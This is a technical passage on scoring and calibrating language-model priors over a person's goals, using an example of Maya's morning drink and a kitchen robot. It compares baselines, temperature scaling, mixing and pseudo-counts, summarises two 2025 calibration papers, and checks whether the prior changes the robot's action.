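The score is hard to interpret without comparisons. A uniform prior over four goals always scores ln 4 = 1.39, and lower scores are better. In the earlier example, Maya's true probabilities were 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the best possible average was 1.22. The lopsided prior averaged 2.32, so a system using it would do better with the uniform prior, which doesn't require a language model.

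Simple counts from earlier episodes are a harder baseline to beat. With K goals and n records from the same situation, counting scores roughly (K − 1)/(2n) worse than the best possible score. A language model's prior of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15 would score 0.047 worse than the best, so counting should match it after about 30 records. A language model's prior is therefore most useful in situations with few or no records, and the test should include some of these situations.

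A reliability plot helps show what kind of error a prior makes. It groups the prior's probabilities by size, across all goals, and plots each group's average against how often the person actually had those goals. Suppose the prior gave a goal a probability of about 0.02 on 150 occasions, and the person had that goal on 12 of them, or 8%. If the goals it gave 0.9 were also correct only 60% of the time, the prior is too concentrated, and flattening it should help. Each common goal should also have its own plot, because too much probability for coffee can cancel out too little for tea when they share one.

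To estimate how many episodes it takes to tell two priors apart, one can take the difference between their log scores in each episode. If this difference has mean d and standard deviation s, the mean is two standard errors from zero after about

n = (2s/d)²

Comparing Maya's true probabilities with the lopsided prior gives d = 1.10 and s = 1.77, so about 10 episodes are enough. Comparing them with 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15 gives d = 0.047 and s = 0.30, which requires about 160. An 80% chance of detecting either difference requires roughly twice as many episodes. The formula assumes that episodes are independent. Observing Maya on a hundred mornings gives good evidence about her, but that evidence is a poor guide to her neighbours.

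### Temperature, mixing and pseudo-counts

The simplest correction for a prior that is too concentrated is to raise every probability to the power 1/T and normalise. This is temperature scaling. Applying it to the finished prior over goals avoids the problems with wordings that come from changing the temperature during sampling. Another option is to mix the prior with a uniform one, replacing each probability p with (1 − λ)p + λ/K.

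| Prior | Coffee | Each other goal | Log loss, coffee true | Log loss, another true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.61 | 2.32 |
| Temperature 3 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 2.03 | 1.26 |
| 10% uniform | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 3.38 | 1.74 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The averages use the same true probabilities for Maya as before. Setting the temperature to 3 also makes the prior respond properly to evidence. After the kettle and the tea tin, the odds favor tea over coffee by 11 to 1, instead of favoring coffee by nearly 2 to 1.

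Temperature can't change the ranking of the goals. If coffee has a higher probability than tea, it still does after both are raised to the same positive power, and goals with equal probabilities stay equal. If most people actually want tea, a high temperature can at best bring the prior close to uniform. Temperature also leaves a probability of zero at zero.

With the lopsided prior, mixing could produce the same result as temperature because the three smaller goals are equally likely. The results differ when the smaller probabilities are unequal. For example, temperature 3 turns a prior of 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001 into 0.56, 0.26, 0.12 and 0.06. A mixture that also lowers the first goal to 0.56 gives the others 0.17, 0.13 and 0.13, which removes most of the differences between them. Mixing works better in small amounts, to set a minimum probability for rare goals. With λ = 0.05, the last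 goal rises from 0.001 to 0.013 and the first falls only to 0.87. Both T and λ should be set to the values that give the best log score on recorded goals, then checked on other episodes.

Pseudo-counts can reorder the goals, because they let the records outweigh the model. The prior counts as w imaginary episodes:

p(g) = (w × prior(g) + count of g) / (w + n)

Suppose w = 10 and the system starts from the lopsided prior. After 20 mornings with 10 for coffee, 4 for tea, 4 for the cat and 2 for something else, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.07. After 100 mornings in the same proportions, they are 0.54, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.09. The method has no effect on the first morning, so it makes sense to flatten the prior beforehand. The counts should include only confirmed goals. If the system counts its own guesses, a prior that favours coffee will bias the records in the same direction.

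### Corrections that require training

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also train it to give better probabilities. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, further trained four preference-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They call this method calibration-aware fine-tuning. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' top answers fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%.

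They compared this with temperature scaling, and also measured the error over all the options, which matters more for a prior. These are the averages over the four models:

| ECE | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer, familiar question sets | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Top answer, new question set | 0.118 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| All options, familiar question sets | 0.093 | 0.039 | 0.067 |
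| All options, new question set | 0.091 | 0.078 | 0.053 |

On familiar questions, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning across all the options for each of the four models, but fine-tuning generalized better to the new set of questions. A team with records from the situation it cares about could reasonably try temperature scaling first.

The results also come from questions with one right answer. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct letter, which has the same form as the log score, so if the training data instead contained many people's recorded goals in similar situations, it would reward the model for matching the proportion of people who had each goal. Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

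*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) uses survey data to correct a model's output without changing the model. The method pairs the probability the model gives each answer with the share of people who chose it, fits a regression to the pairs, and normalises the corrected values. This improved the results by an average of 16.3 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, and it helped in 94.8% of the settings tested.

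The correction also made the choice of readout matter much less. With prompts that didn't describe a particular group, stated distributions rose from 80.1 to 85.1, while counts of five sampled answers rose from 64.0 to 84.6. One to ten examples were often enough, but each was a whole distribution from a survey. In Maya's case, collecting one might take a hundred mornings.

Some of the gain may come from discarding the model's output. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and readout in the main results for these prompts had the same score, 80.3. A regression that gives every answer the same value would explain this, because normalising those values always produces a uniform distribution. This explanation is a guess based on the published scores, but it is a good reason to compare any corrected prior with a uniform one. The correction also lowered the scores of some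 groups that the models already matched well. Averaged over five models, Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6, while Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1.

### Checking whether the action changes

A system doesn't need an exact prior if every plausible one leads to the same action. To check whether they do, one can rerun the inference with the prior from each readout and compare the resulting actions.

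Suppose a kitchen robot can fetch coffee, fetch tea or ask Maya which she wants. The penalty is 10 for fetching the wrong thing and 3 for asking, so the robot should fetch a drink only if the probability that she wants it is above 0.7. In the table, the tea tin observation is again 35 times as likely if Maya wants tea as it is under any other goal.

| Readout | Prior: coffee, tea, cat, other | Coffee after the kettle | Action | Tea after the tin | Action |
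|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.67, 0.20, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.68 | Ask | 0.94 | Fetch tea |
| Stated probabilities | 0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60 | Ask | 0.95 | Fetch tea |
| Sampling frequencies | 0.93, 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.92 | Fetch coffee | 0.74 | Fetch tea |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.36 | Ask | 0.98 | Fetch tea |

The choice of readout makes no difference after the tea tin, but after the kettle alone it determines whether the robot asks. If we leave out the two minor goals, the robot fetches coffee when coffee is more than 3.5 times as likely as tea in the prior. The ratio from the token probabilities is 3.35, so a slightly different prompt could also change the action.

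The readouts may share the same reporting bias, so adding a uniform prior and a count-based prior makes the check stricter. Where the actions still differ, the robot can ask Maya for her goal. The goals she gives are the most useful ones to record first, because they come from situations where the prior affects what the robot does.
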